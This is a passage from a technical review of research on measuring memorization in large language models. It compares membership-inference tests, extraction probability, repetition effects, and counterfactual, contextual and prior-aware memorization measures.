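An older family of tests needs access to the target model's probabilities. Shi, Ajith and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models*, reasoned that a text new to a model will usually contain a few tokens to which the model assigns very low probability, while a text from its training data will contain fewer. Their method, Min-K% Prob, averages the log probabilities of the k% of tokens that are least likely under the target model, and they chose k = 20. A high average suggests that the model was trained on the text.

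In the lighthouse sentence, 20% is three of the 15 tokens. For the model that never trained on the sentence, the three least likely are "Od", "lighthouse" and "Brenn", with an average surprisal of 13.3 bits. For the model that memorized it, they are "lighthouse", "The" and the first comma, with an average of 5.7 bits. The method works in this case, but it has no reference model, so a sentence made of clichés would also look memorized even if the model had not memorized it.

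Researchers usually grade such tests by AUC, the chance that a random training text scores higher than a random unseen text. Guessing gives 0.5. Shi and colleagues reported an average AUC of 0.72 for their test on WikiMIA, a set of old and new Wikipedia articles, compared with 0.67 for a test that used the surprisal of the whole text. On books, the two tests scored 0.88 and 0.84.

Later work found that much of this success did not come from memorization. In *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) trained a simple classifier on word counts, without using a language model. It separated BookMIA's old books from its new ones with an AUC of 0.91. *LLM Dataset Inference* (2024) found that Min-K% Prob could distinguish older Wikipedia articles from ones from after 2023 even when the model had trained on neither set.

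This problem also affects the book results for surprising words, since they come from BookMIA, and Ravichander and colleagues acknowledge it. It is probably less serious for these results, because a difference in style can lower a text's average surprisal but isn't enough by itself for a model to fill in a missing word. The popular books may still have contained words that were easier to guess.

Two 2026 benchmarks removed the difference in dates between seen and unseen texts. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) took Pythia models partway through training and compared texts they had already trained on with texts still to come, where only a random shuffle determined which came first. Min-K% Prob scored 0.49 to 0.50, which is chance. *OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) matched seen and unseen texts by quality, date and vocabulary where possible. Min-K% Prob averaged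 0.66 across all stages of training and 0.57 on pretraining data, the large general collection that a model trains on first. The surprisal of the whole text scored 0.65 and 0.56, so concentrating on the least likely tokens gained about 0.01.

Pretraining data may be hard to detect because a model usually trains on each text only once or a few times. Janicki and colleagues point out that popular books are an exception because many websites copy them. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (2024) argues that nobody can know how often a test for training data gives false alarms without a proper sample of texts that the model could have trained on but didn't, and that no such sample exists for commercial models.

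Surprising positions can be informative even in easy texts. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) looks only at positions where the model predicts the wrong token and measures a shift in probability there. The average shift was about 0.27 higher for training texts than for unseen ones in both the easiest and hardest fifths of texts.

### Rare words as cues

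Rare words can also help a model start reciting. Stoehr, Gordon and colleagues (2024), in *Localizing Paragraph Memorization in Language Models*, studied GPT-Neo 125M, a small model with public training data. Among 13,450 paragraphs, they found 442 for which the model, given the first 50 tokens (the prefix), could produce the next 50 exactly. They then replaced each token of the prefix, one at a time, with a random one. In one paragraph, replacing the word "email" cut the number of correct tokens before the first mistake by 45, although the word came about 20 tokens before the end of the prefix. On average, though, memorized paragraphs were harder to disrupt than others.

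Stoehr and colleagues traced part of this effect to an attention head in an early layer. Attention heads let a model draw on earlier tokens, and this one attended mostly to the rarest tokens in a paragraph. The correlation between its attention to a token and how common that token was is −0.97. They suggest that the model may use a paragraph's rare words as a signature for looking up the rest.

The head was only one of many components, across many layers, involved in memorization. Such heads may not be specific to memorization. *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019) found a similar head in translation models. That head pointed to the rarest word in about two-thirds of the sentences that contained an uncommon word.

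The finding also concerns the cue rather than the text that follows it. A distinctive word at the start can trigger a long run of formulaic text. The paragraphs GPT-Neo reproduced included newsletter sign-up notices and a baseball trademark statement.

### Confident predictions and memorized templates

Tests that use surprising words can miss other text a model has memorized. Slonski (2024), in *Detecting Memorization in Large Language Models*, argues that looking for tokens the model predicts with near certainty doesn't reliably find it, because a model is just as confident about common phrases and text repeated from earlier in the context.

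Slonski compared Pythia 1B's internal activity on 100 memorized texts, such as speeches and licenses, with its activity on similar texts it had not memorized. A single neuron separated the two groups of tokens with 99% accuracy. Slonski then used one neuron to label two million tokens from a larger collection and trained a classifier on those labels. The classifier reached 99.9% accuracy, though that figure partly measures agreement with the neuron that supplied the labels. Accuracy stayed near 100% on a smaller set where the memorized and unmemorized texts were of the same kinds.

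Some sequences that the classifier marked as memorized had a high average loss, which is unusual for memorized text. Slonski read 1,000 of them. In 79%, the model had memorized most of the sequence and failed at only a few tokens. Many of these were templates, such as web pages that use the same wording for different organizations and change only the name and details. Another 18% were calls to action and disclaimers, which Slonski did not consider truly memorized.

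On a template page, the surprising words, such as the organization's name, are the ones the model has not memorized. Ravichander and colleagues' test would mask that name, the model would get it wrong, and the test would count the page as not memorized even if the model could reproduce everything else.

Surprising words can therefore be good places to test for memory even when the model has also stored a great deal about more predictable words. As in the variation on the form-letter example, many tokens with 1 bit of surprisal each can together hold more memory than a few very surprising ones. A test that masks only words with more than 17 bits of surprisal would skip all of those 1-bit tokens.

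## The evidence that models reproduce predictable text most

When researchers give a model the beginning of a training text and let it continue, the texts it recites word for word are often licenses, email footers and other formulaic material. This is the main evidence for the rival view that memory lies mostly in predictable text. The pattern arises partly because a model is likely to recite a long passage only if every token in it is likely, so text that was already nearly predictable takes the least memory to recite.

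### Why a recitation needs every token

Most tests for extractable memorization let the model pick its likeliest token at each step (greedy decoding) and record only whether it reproduced the suffix. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, instead calculated how likely a model is to write the exact suffix when it picks tokens at random according to their probabilities. The answer is the product of the suffix's token probabilities, each given the prefix and the true tokens before it:

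P(suffix given prefix) = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₅₀

The probability of a 50-token suffix is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so it shrinks quickly. If every token has a probability of 90%, the whole suffix has a probability of about 0.5%. For a 100-token suffix, it is 0.0027%. Cooper and colleagues count a suffix as extracted if its probability is at least 0.1%, which for 50 tokens requires a geometric mean of about 87% per token. This means the suffix's total surprisal under the target model can be at most about 10 bits, or 0.2 bits per token.

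A single unlearned token can use up all ten bits. With "The lighthouse keeper" as the prefix, the other 12 tokens of the lighthouse sentence have 4.1 bits of surprisal in total under the model that memorized it, so the model writes them exactly about 6% of the time. If the same model had learned everything except "Brenn", which kept its original 13 bits, the total would be 17 bits and the probability about 1 in 131,000. Cooper and colleagues' method would probably give a probability of zero, because it allows only the model's 40 most likely tokens at each step.

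Under the ten-bit limit, predictable text takes less memory to make extractable. The form letter with four blanks has about 40 bits of surprisal under the reference model, so a target model has to save about 31 bits to make it extractable. Fifty tokens of prose at 3 bits each have 150 bits, so the target has to save 140, which is enough memory to make four form letters extractable. This supports the rival view about which texts a model recites, but not about where the memory sits within them, since nearly all of those 31 bits belong to the form letter's four surprising tokens.

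In *Skewed Memorization in Large Language Models*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2025) used the same product of token probabilities to model how far a recitation gets before its first mistake. If each token has the same probability p of being right, the average run is p/(1 − p) tokens, or 9 tokens at 90% and 99 at 99%. The run lengths they measured in a fine-tuned Llama model came close to this pattern. Small differences in how predictable each token is can therefore produce large differences in how much a model recites.

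Exact matching also misses some memorization. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from *The Great Gatsby*. Llama 1 13B writes the exact suffix 14% of the time, but a slightly different version is a little more likely, so a greedy test records a failure. The exact suffix and two close variants have a combined probability of 36%. Counting near misses raised the probability for some other suffixes from zero to more than 85%, and it raised the share of Wikipedia passages that could be extracted from OLMo 2 32B from 1.42% to 2.57%.

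In the distillation experiments, Borkar and colleagues also found 1,104 passages that an ordinary fine-tuned model reproduced closely but not exactly. A looser test that accepts such near matches can also detect template pages like the ones Slonski found.

### Repetition and whole books

Repetition in the training data is the best-established cause of recitation. *Understanding Memorization in Large Language Models* (Álvarez Lucendo, 2026), a master's thesis at Delft, reviews the older findings. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues found that recitation increases roughly with the logarithm of the number of copies in the training data, and also with model size and prompt length. Katherine Lee and colleagues found that removing near-duplicates from the data substantially reduces recitation. The copies don't have to be exact, because models can memorize text from partly overlapping fragments, as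 shown in work by Shilov and colleagues cited in *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025).

This complicates the rival view, because the most repeated text on the web is often also formulaic. Counting the passages that models reproduce doesn't show whether they reproduce them because of repetition or predictability.

Chen, Han and Miyao (2026), in *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels*, counted the kinds of text that 20 models from six families had memorized, using prefixes and suffixes of 32 tokens. In most families, highly structured text such as code and math made up the largest share, including 74% for Pythia 12B and 59% for OpenLLaMA 13B. The tokens in memorized sequences also tended to be more common, although the models recited some sequences of rare tokens and failed to recite many sequences of common ones.

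Free text made up a larger share of what larger models reproduced, rising from 22% in OpenLLaMA 3B to 28% in the 13B version. All these shares depend on the sources sampled and how the researchers classified them. In OLMo 2 32B, free text was the largest category at 48%, partly because Chen and colleagues counted a collection of mixed text as free text.

Models can also recite long texts that are not formulaic, such as books. Cooper and colleagues (2025) tested 14 models with public weights on 200 books, calculating the extraction probability every ten characters. Most of the models had not memorized most of the books, in whole or in part. But Llama 3.1 70B had memorized *1984* and the first Harry Potter book almost entirely. Given only the first few words of the Harry Potter book's opening chapter, it produced a nearly perfect copy of the whole book.

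No reference model without access to the book could have come close to that. At 3 bits per token, a novel of 100,000 tokens contains 300,000 bits, about a millionth of what a model with 70 billion parameters could store at 3.6 bits per parameter. The model therefore has enough space for any one book, and the number of copies and quotations in the training data probably explains why it can recite Harry Potter but not some other books.

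Researchers have since extracted books from commercial models too. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) counts long, nearly exact blocks of text, because requiring an exact match over thousands of tokens is too strict.

### Entropy and edit distance

Huang and colleagues provide the most direct quantitative evidence for the rival view. They tested OLMo-2-7B on 300,000 passages from its training data and grouped the passages by the number of single-token insertions, deletions or replacements needed to turn the model's output into the original 50-token suffix. They then computed the pooled entropy of the original suffixes in each group.

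They call the number of edits the "memorization score", but "edit distance" is a clearer name because a high score means the model remembered little. The score runs from 0 for a perfect recitation to 50 for a complete miss.

Entropy rose almost linearly with edit distance, with a correlation of 0.945. The fitted line runs from 3.7 bits at distance 0 to 10.8 bits at distance 50. Similar lines fit OLMo-1B, OpenLLaMA and Pythia. In OLMo-1B, however, the correlation for single passages was only about 0.6. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the small number of tokens in each passage, and they acknowledge that their method can't predict how well a model will reproduce a particular text.

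This result is weaker evidence about surprisal than it seems, because pooled entropy ignores word order. A pool of phone numbers, with each digit a separate token, would have an entropy of at most 3.3 bits, which is below the bottom of the fitted line, even though nobody could guess the digits. Huang and colleagues also ran a file-compression program, which takes order into account, on each pool. If the best-recited text were the most compressible, compressed size should have risen with edit distance. Instead, it had almost no relationship with edit distance in OLMo-2-7B (a correlation of −0.26) and fell as edit distance rose in OpenLLaMA-7B (−0.69).

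The low end of the line is also unreliable. The model reproduces few passages accurately, so the pools there are small, and small samples tend to understate entropy. In a version of OLMo-2 trained to follow instructions, the pool with the lowest edit distance had only 15 tokens, so its entropy couldn't exceed 3.9 bits. When Huang and colleagues merged neighboring pools, so that distances 0 to 3 formed one pool, the line still rose, from about 9 bits to about 11.5, but most of the 7-bit difference disappeared.

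The pool of perfect recitations doesn't fit the line well either. In OLMo-2-7B it contained about 1,000 distinct tokens and used them fairly evenly, which suggests an entropy of at least 7 bits, not 3.7. Entropy fell as edit distance rose when measured relative to the maximum possible for each pool's number of distinct tokens. The passages that models recite best seem to use a small vocabulary without relying on a few very common tokens. Huang and colleagues suspect that many of these passages are code or numbers.

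The most damaging test used about 2,000 items from LiveBench, a benchmark newer than OLMo-2's training data, so the model had never seen them. Entropy again rose with edit distance (correlation 0.965), which memory can't explain. In one example, the model came within two edits of the original because the text was a table full of zeros. Simple text is easy to continue correctly whether or not the model has memorized it, and researchers disagree about whether such successes should count as memorization.

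Huang and colleagues used the remaining differences between the lines to tell training data from unseen data, and got eight of ten cases right. In both failures, the training and unseen texts came from the same mix of sources, and the fitted lines started at almost the same height (6.2 and 6.3 bits for one pair, 2.9 and 3.0 for the other). In those cases the line evidently reflects the kind of text much more than the model's memory of it.

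The trend holds across most subjects. Huang and colleagues sorted the OLMo-1B passages into 16 topics and found correlations from 0.75 to 0.91. Genetics and biomedical research had the lowest correlations.

### Predicting what fine-tuning will memorize

In *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models*, Borkar, Mireshghallah and Smith (2026) ran a better test by measuring how predictable each text was before the model trained on it. They started with finished models from the Pythia, Qwen and Llama families, each with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and computed several features of each text. They then trained each model once on a million new sequences and checked which ones it could reproduce. They excluded sequences that the original model could already reproduce, and for the main results they also removed near-duplicates from the data used to build and test their predictor of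 memorization.

The features were of three types. The text feature is the compressed size of the sequence. The loss features are the sequence's perplexity under the original model and how much the loss varies from token to token. The gradient features measure how strongly the model would adjust its weights in response to the text, and how much its loss on the text would fall after a single training step. The table shows how well each type predicted memorization in Pythia 1.4B, measured by the AUC for ranking memorized sequences above the rest.

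| Fine-tuning data | Share memorized | Text | Loss | Gradient | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages (FineWeb) | 0.015% | 0.62 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Older books (PG-19) | 0.053% | 0.60 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Math pages (OpenWebMath) | 0.31% | 0.74 | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Code (The Stack) | 2.56% | 0.63 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| Chatbot conversations (WildChat) | 4.09% | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.90 |
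| Company emails (Enron) | 4.59% | 0.66 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

This is the best evidence for the rival view. On average, training makes a model able to recite the sequences that had low surprisal under the original model, which is in effect a reference model. The distillation experiments couldn't show this because they measured perplexity only after training. Compressed size was a weak predictor, so the important factor is the text's predictability to a model that has learned the language, rather than the repetition a compression program can detect.

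Memorized sequences also had losses that varied less from token to token. The product formula predicts this, since one very surprising token is enough to stop a recitation. But the evenness may partly be a side effect of their low average loss, because losses that are all close to zero can't vary much.

Models can also memorize sequences that don't start with low loss. Borkar and colleagues put a sequence in a low-loss group if its average loss was below 0.1 per token (0.14 bits). They grouped the other sequences by how much one training step reduced their loss, compared with sequences that had a similar starting loss. The reduction could be large (the top quarter), small (the bottom quarter) or moderate. The table shows the percentage of Pythia's memorized sequences in each group.

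| Fine-tuning data | Low loss at start | Higher loss, fast drop | Higher loss, moderate drop | Higher loss, slow drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 23 | 39 | 31 | 7 |
| Older books | 14 | 56 | 25 | 5 |
| Math pages | 20 | 61 | 16 | 3 |
| Code | 18 | 44 | 29 | 9 |
| Chatbot conversations | 6 | 28 | 45 | 21 |
| Company emails | 16 | 57 | 23 | 4 |

In the low-loss group, a 50-token suffix has at most about 7 bits of surprisal before fine-tuning, which therefore had very little left to store. Most of these suffixes would already have passed Cooper and colleagues' ten-bit test, even though the original model's greedy output contained a mistake.

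But this group made up at most 27% of the memorized sequences in each of the three models. Most memorized sequences started with a higher loss, and in five of the six datasets, Pythia learned a disproportionate number of them fast. The exception was chatbot conversations, where the fast, moderate and slow groups were close to the quarter, half and quarter expected by chance. This helps explain why memorization was hardest to predict in that dataset.

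Repetition probably affects these results too, despite the removal of near-duplicates. Pythia's original training data are public, so Borkar and colleagues could count how often short phrases from each suffix occurred in them. Phrases from the low-loss group were by far the most common. In the code dataset, the median count was about 97,500 for that group and 637 for the fast-drop group. The original model therefore probably predicted the low-loss text well partly because it remembered similar text.

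They then compared memorized sequences with others that had nearly the same starting loss and the same drop after one step. Among the fast-drop math sequences, phrases from the memorized ones occurred a median of 4,700 times elsewhere in the fine-tuning data, compared with 35 times for the rest. In the emails, phrases from the memorized sequences were less common than those from the others, apparently because so many emails share headers and disclaimers, but they were more common when the researchers counted longer phrases. So even among similarly predictable texts, the model tended to memorize the ones whose phrases appeared more often elsewhere in the data.

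Borkar and colleagues also used the predictor to reduce memorization. When they removed the 10% of sequences with the highest predicted risk and trained Qwen 1.5B again, the share of code it memorized fell from 3.72% to 1.87%, and the share of math pages fell from 0.86% to 0.01%. Removing a random 10% made little difference. Perplexity on new text from the same source rose by at most 1.6%. Removing whole sequences that are easy to learn can therefore help prevent recitation, but the experiment didn't test whether the model also lost knowledge those sequences contained.

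### Random strings and the cues that identify them

Lower entropy can make random strings harder to memorize. In *Understanding Memorisation in LLMs*, Speicher, Khan and colleagues (2024) found that models learned high-entropy random strings before low-entropy ones. They trained models up to 100 times on a random string of 1,024 letters, drawn from an alphabet of 2, 4, 7, 13 or 26 letters. At first the models only learned which letters occurred, and their accuracy leveled off at that of a random guess among those letters. Accuracy in this phase was higher for strings with few letters, because a guess between two letters is right half the time.

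After that, the models began to learn which letter came at each position, and they learned the strings with more distinct letters faster. They finished the 13- and 26-letter strings first, while Pythia-1B and Phi-2.7B didn't finish the two- and four-letter strings within 100 passes. To check that this was due to entropy and not the number of letters, the researchers used all 26 letters but made "a" more common, which lowers the entropy. The models again learned the lower-entropy strings more slowly.

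The two-letter string contains 1,024 bits and the 26-letter string about 4,800, so the models learned nearly five times as much information in less time. This may be partly because the 26-letter string produces a larger error signal. For a model guessing at random, the signal is 1 per token with two letters and 1.92 with 26.

Another likely reason is that a model has to identify its position in the string before it can recall the next letter. This usually takes more than ten preceding letters in a random string of this length built from two letters, but only about three in one built from 26.

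Álvarez Lucendo's thesis develops this idea into a general explanation, arguing that memorization speed depends on how hard it is to identify the right continuation from its context. The thesis tests this on small models trained from scratch. When half the training sequences came from Wikipedia and half were random digits, the model memorized the Wikipedia text faster, but it memorized the random sequences faster when their tokens came from a vocabulary of 1,000 or 10,000.

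The cleanest experiment kept the suffixes equally surprising and changed only the prefixes. Every prefix contained 240 bits of information and every suffix 350 bits. In one dataset, the prefix was 120 tokens long with four possible values per token, and in another it was 24 tokens long with 1,024 possible values. The model memorized the suffixes faster when the prefix had fewer, more distinctive tokens. With four values, two sequences have the same token at a given position a quarter of the time, so the model has to combine many positions to tell them apart, whereas one or two positions are usually enough with 1,024 values.

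Further experiments varied the rule that linked each suffix token to its context. Models memorized fastest when the previous token and the position determined the next token, slower when they also needed a token from a fixed place in the prefix, and slowest when that place kept changing. These comparisons are less convincing because the simplest rule left at most 5,000 arbitrary facts to memorize, while the rule with a fixed extra token allowed up to 500,000. Álvarez Lucendo acknowledges that the suffixes in the harder datasets were more varied.

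The explanation fits Stoehr and colleagues' finding that rare words can act as cues for recitation. It also suggests that surprising tokens in the prefix help the model identify the text, while those in the suffix increase the number of bits it has to store before it can recite the text. Li and colleagues similarly argue that a model is less likely to recite any one continuation when similar prefixes lead to many different ones.

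It is unclear whether this matters much in ordinary text. Álvarez Lucendo added unique identifiers to Wikipedia passages, translated their prefixes, and trained on groups of paraphrases. None of these changes detectably affected the speed of memorization. Álvarez Lucendo suggests that ordinary language already contains so many cues that adding or removing one makes no difference, but accepts that the explanation may not hold outside artificial data.

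The random-string results don't contradict Borkar and colleagues' findings on real text, because "low entropy" means different things in the two cases. Predictable prose has low surprisal because the context makes the next word easy to guess. In a random two-letter string, each letter has 1 bit of surprisal and the context doesn't help predict it, so the chance of guessing a 50-letter suffix is about 1 in 10¹⁵. A second reason is that Speicher and colleagues measured how quickly a model learns a string it sees repeatedly, while Borkar and colleagues measured which of a million sequences a model can reproduce after a single pass.

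The answer can depend on how researchers measure memorization, even for the same training run. Speicher and colleagues found that models learn the letters of a string in no particular order, so a model may know most of a string and still fail to recite any long stretch of it. *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a more extreme case, in which a recitation test showed almost total memorization of a low-entropy artificial language and none of a high-entropy one. Measures that subtract what the model could have predicted without training on a string showed instead that it had memorized nearly all of the high-entropy strings.

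## Whether reproducing predictable text counts as memorizing it

Most current models can count from 1 to 1,000 without a mistake, and that list almost certainly appears in their training data. A test for extractable memorization would count the list as memorized, even though a model that has learned to count can produce it without storing it. Researchers have therefore proposed measures that subtract what a model could have written without training on the text. Under these measures, much of the evidence for memory in predictable text disappears. But they also give low scores to anything a model learned from many documents, whether or not the model stores it.

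### Training with and without a text

Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, wanted to separate memory of particular documents from common knowledge such as "Paris is a city in France". They define the counterfactual memorization of a training text x as

mem(x) = E[M(A(S), x), where S contains x] − E[M(A(S′), x), where S′ does not contain x]

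S and S′ are random subsets of the training data, A(S) is the model trained on S, and E is an average over many such models. M is accuracy, the share of tokens in x that the model's top guess gets right, given the true tokens before each one. For the list of numbers, both averages are close to 100%, so the score is close to zero. For the lighthouse sentence, only the models that trained on it would get the name and date right, so the score is high.

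The researchers trained 400 small models (about 112 million parameters) on each of three datasets: news articles, web pages and Wikipedia. Each model trained on a random quarter of about 2.1 million documents, so any one document was in the training data of about 100 models and missing from about 300. The researchers could then use the same 400 models to score every document, because training separate models for each one would have taken far too much computation. On average, accuracy was 16 to 17 percentage points higher on training documents than on new ones.

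These are some of the scores for news pages:

| Document | Score |
|---|---|
| News report printed in capital letters | 0.65 |
| Page mixing English and Arabic | 0.58 |
| Soup recipe with a list of ingredients | 0.58 |
| Report about a student's suspension | 0.28 |
| Two nearly identical notices about stock options | 0.04 each |

Television listings and car advertisements also scored high on counterfactual memorization. Pages about individual zip codes scored very low, as did Wikipedia entries that use one sentence pattern for many small places in Virginia. So the formulaic text that is common in recitation tests mostly scores low. Recitation becomes more likely with more copies of a text, but among the roughly 38,000 news documents with at least one near-duplicate, counterfactual memorization fell as the number of near-duplicates rose (a correlation of −0.39).

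This is good support for the storage form of the claim at the level of documents, since unusual documents score higher. But scores peaked at medium difficulty, not among the most surprising documents. Garbled or foreign-language pages often scored low because even the models trained on them couldn't learn them. Documents with scores above 0.4 also influenced predictions for new documents noticeably less. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues suspect that many of these high-scoring documents are low-quality text that contains nothing useful for predicting other documents.

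The score is a poor guide to where memorization occurs within a document, because accuracy gives every token the same weight. The form letter has 46 easy tokens and four blanks. A model that never trained on it gets 46 of the 50 tokens right, and one that memorized it gets all 50, so the score is only 0.08, even though memorization saved about 40 bits, nearly all of them at the four blanks. A template can therefore score low even when the model has memorized all of the few tokens that distinguish one copy from another.

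### The best prediction without the text

Ghosh, Das and colleagues propose a stricter measure, contextual memorization, in *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models*. They compare an English speaker and a German speaker who both learn a German paragraph by heart. The German speaker could have guessed many of the words, so reciting it takes less memory. They argue that a measure of memorization should give the two speakers different scores.

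They use loss instead of accuracy, and they follow the model through repeated passes over its training data:

contextual memorization = (lowest loss without the text − current loss with the text) ÷ lowest loss without the text

The "lowest loss without the text" is the lowest loss on the text that a model trained on everything else reaches at any point in its training. If the current loss is above that level, the score is zero. Apart from the unit, the numerator is the number of bits saved per token, with the best model that never trained on the text as the reference. Contextual memorization is therefore closely related to Morris and colleagues' compression measure.

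Their version of counterfactual memorization also uses loss, but it compares the two models after the same number of passes. The difference matters because the loss of the model trained without the text first falls, as it learns the language, and later rises, as it starts to memorize other texts. Here is an invented example with losses in bits per token:

| Pass | Loss with the text | Loss without the text | Counterfactual score | Contextual score |
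|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 3 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.80 | 0.67 |

After the second pass, the model trained on the text has a slightly lower loss on it than the model that wasn't, so the counterfactual score is positive. The contextual score is still zero because ordinary learning would eventually have brought the loss down to 1.5 anyway. On the fourth pass, part of the counterfactual score comes from a rise in the other model's loss. That model's lowest loss can never be higher than its loss at a given pass, so contextual memorization never starts earlier than counterfactual memorization and never has a higher score.

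Ghosh and colleagues tested the measures on 18 models from six families, using artificial languages. In each language, a grammar builds strings through a series of choices between rules. Entropy here is the average surprisal of a whole string under the grammar. It is high when the options are equally likely, because the strings vary widely, and low when one option has a 95% chance each time, because a few strings occur often. The models trained on 16 to 1,024 strings for 50 passes.

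For comparison, the researchers also used a simple recitation test, which counts a string as memorized once its loss falls below 0.2. By this test, Mistral-7B memorized a common string after 6 passes, a less common one after 10 and a rare one after 12 in one experiment. The order reversed under the other two measures. A common string shares most of its rules with other strings, so even a model that never trained on it can predict it well, and its loss must fall further before those measures count it as memorized. At least one other language didn't follow this pattern.

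The measures also disagreed about whole languages. The fixed cutoff found memorization only in the low-entropy language, while the other measures found it in nearly every high-entropy string and a sizable part of the low-entropy strings.

Two of the grammars in the paper show how a fixed cutoff can produce this result. Each of their strings has 72 digits and takes 36 choices. In the high-entropy language, each choice has even odds and carries 1 bit, so a model that has learned the grammar perfectly but memorized no strings has an average loss of 0.5 bits per digit, or 0.35 nats. In the low-entropy language, the odds are 95%, each choice carries only 0.29 bits on average, and such a model's loss is 0.10 nats. The cutoff is 0.2 nats, so a model can pass the test in the low-entropy language without memorizing anything, but in the high-entropy language it can fail even if memory supplies two-fifths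 of the information in a string.

The three measures diverged further as the training set grew. The models got better at predicting new strings, and the fixed cutoff counted more strings as memorized. The other two measures fell, as Morris and colleagues' estimate of unintended memorization did.

These experiments confirm that training on a particular string makes the most consistent difference when the string has high surprisal under the grammar. They don't show that a model trained on web text memorizes most of the surprising passages in that text. The training sets were tiny, the models went over them 50 times, and the count of memorized strings includes any string with a score above zero, however small.

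### Testing recited passages on a second model

Retraining a large model for every text of interest is impractical, so Ghosh and colleagues took 10,000 strings that Pythia-1B could recite and tested them on OLMo-1B, a model of the same size trained on a different collection. OLMo got at least 90% of the tokens right for 52% of the strings, and it did as well as Pythia or better on 39%. Their printed examples include lists of consecutive dates, numbered variables in computer code, repetitions of "lorem ipsum", a software license and a passage from the Bible. They conclude that these strings are predictable from context and that recitation tests greatly exaggerate how much models memorize.

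That is convincing for the dates and the numbered variables, but not for all of the examples. The Bible and common software licenses are surely in both models' training data. One of the strings contains a 64-character security code that many websites copy from the same template. The code is a hash, in effect a random sequence carrying 384 bits, so knowledge of language or programming wouldn't help a model continue it. Both models continued it perfectly, so both must have memorized it. The 52% therefore includes both predictable text and text that the two models memorized separately, and the test can't separate the two. Using a reference model trained on the same text hides memorization here, as it did in Zhang, Shang and Li's comparison of references.

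### Suffixes that are likely after any prefix

Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh (2026), in *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization*, propose a test that needs no second model. They start from Bayes' rule for a prefix p and a suffix s:

P(s given p) = P(s) × P(p given s) ÷ P(p)

A suffix can have a high probability because it is common everywhere, which makes P(s) large. It can also have a high probability because it belongs with this prefix in particular, which makes the rest of the expression large. After "The murder was committed by", a model may well write "John Doe", but only because that name is the usual placeholder in English. The researchers count a passage as memorized only if it meets two conditions:

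P(s given p) > m and P(s given p) ÷ P(s) > n

They estimate P(s) by giving the model 5,000 random prefixes from the training data and averaging the probability of the suffix after each one. The base-2 logarithm of the ratio of the suffix's probability after its original prefix to this average is the number of bits by which the original prefix lowers the suffix's surprisal.

Tiwari and colleagues checked the ratio against counterfactual memorization using small GPT-2 models trained on Wikipedia text. They selected 50 passages that end in a name, ranging from "United States of America", which occurs about 500 times in the data, to names that occur once. For each passage, they trained another model without it. The two measures correlated at 0.71, or 0.65 by rank. That is a reasonable match for a test that takes little compute, but 50 passages tested on small models can't show that it holds for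 large ones.

They then applied the test to models from the OPT and Llama families with up to 13 billion parameters. In the largest models, between 55% and 90% of the passages that an ordinary extraction test would call memorized failed the ratio condition. The failure rate was highest for four-token names, many of which belonged to well-known people and places. Even among extractable passages that occur only once in the training data, about 40% failed. The failure rate generally rose with model size, which fits the idea that larger models can reproduce more training text without having memorized it.

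The names with the highest ratios were obscure, such as the name of a small political club. A web search for the passage with the highest ratio found only one page. This supports the detection form of the claim, because producing a rare name after one particular prefix is good evidence that a model has memorized the passage.

But the ratio measures how strongly the suffix depends on the prefix, and a suffix can depend on its prefix without being memorized. In the counting example, "501, 502, 503" is almost certain after "498, 499, 500" and extremely unlikely after a random prefix. The ratio is therefore enormous, and the test would wrongly call the list memorized. The long passages with high ratios that Tiwari and colleagues print include several blocks of structured data, where a model may be following a pattern set by the prefix.

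The results also depend on where the researchers set the limits. They set n to the average ratio for a few stock phrases, such as "Thank you for your time and consideration", so some of those phrases probably pass the test. For 50-token suffixes, changing n had little effect on the count, but the count was only 4 to 29 passages per model.

The scores for those long suffixes are also surprisingly low, ranging from about 1.5 to 10 even for passages from novels. If a passage has 150 bits of surprisal after an unrelated prefix and the model can recite it after the right one, the ratio of the two probabilities should have dozens of digits. The printed scores look more like averages per token. If so, they would dilute memory concentrated in a few tokens, as accuracy does. The form letter's 40 bits, spread over 50 tokens, would give a score of about 1.7, close to the lowest scores in the paper.

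### Kinds of recited text

Other researchers keep the ordinary recitation test and sort the passages that pass it. Prashanth, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect*, took every training passage that the Pythia models could recite, using prefixes and suffixes of 32 tokens, and divided them into three classes:

| Class | Rule | Share of recited passages |
|---|---|---|
| Recite | At least six copies in the training data | The majority in every model |
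| Reconstruct | A repeating or counting pattern | Most of the remainder in small models |
| Recollect | Neither of these | 4.5% in the smallest model, 11.3% in the largest |

Software licenses, web-page boilerplate and religious texts are typical of the recite class. The reconstruct class, which includes the list of numbers from 1 to 1,000, hardly grew with model size, probably because counting is easy even for small models. The recollect class grew fastest, both as models got larger and during most of the largest model's training.

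Prashanth and colleagues acknowledge that the recite and reconstruct classes might be nearly empty under a counterfactual definition. Removing one copy of a recited license would leave many others in the training data, and a model can continue a counting pattern without training on that example. If those classes were nearly empty, at most about 11% of the passages the largest Pythia model reproduces would count as memorized. That share is much smaller than the 48% of passages on which OLMo-1B fell short of 90% accuracy, partly because the OLMo comparison used a smaller Pythia model and did not remove text with many copies.

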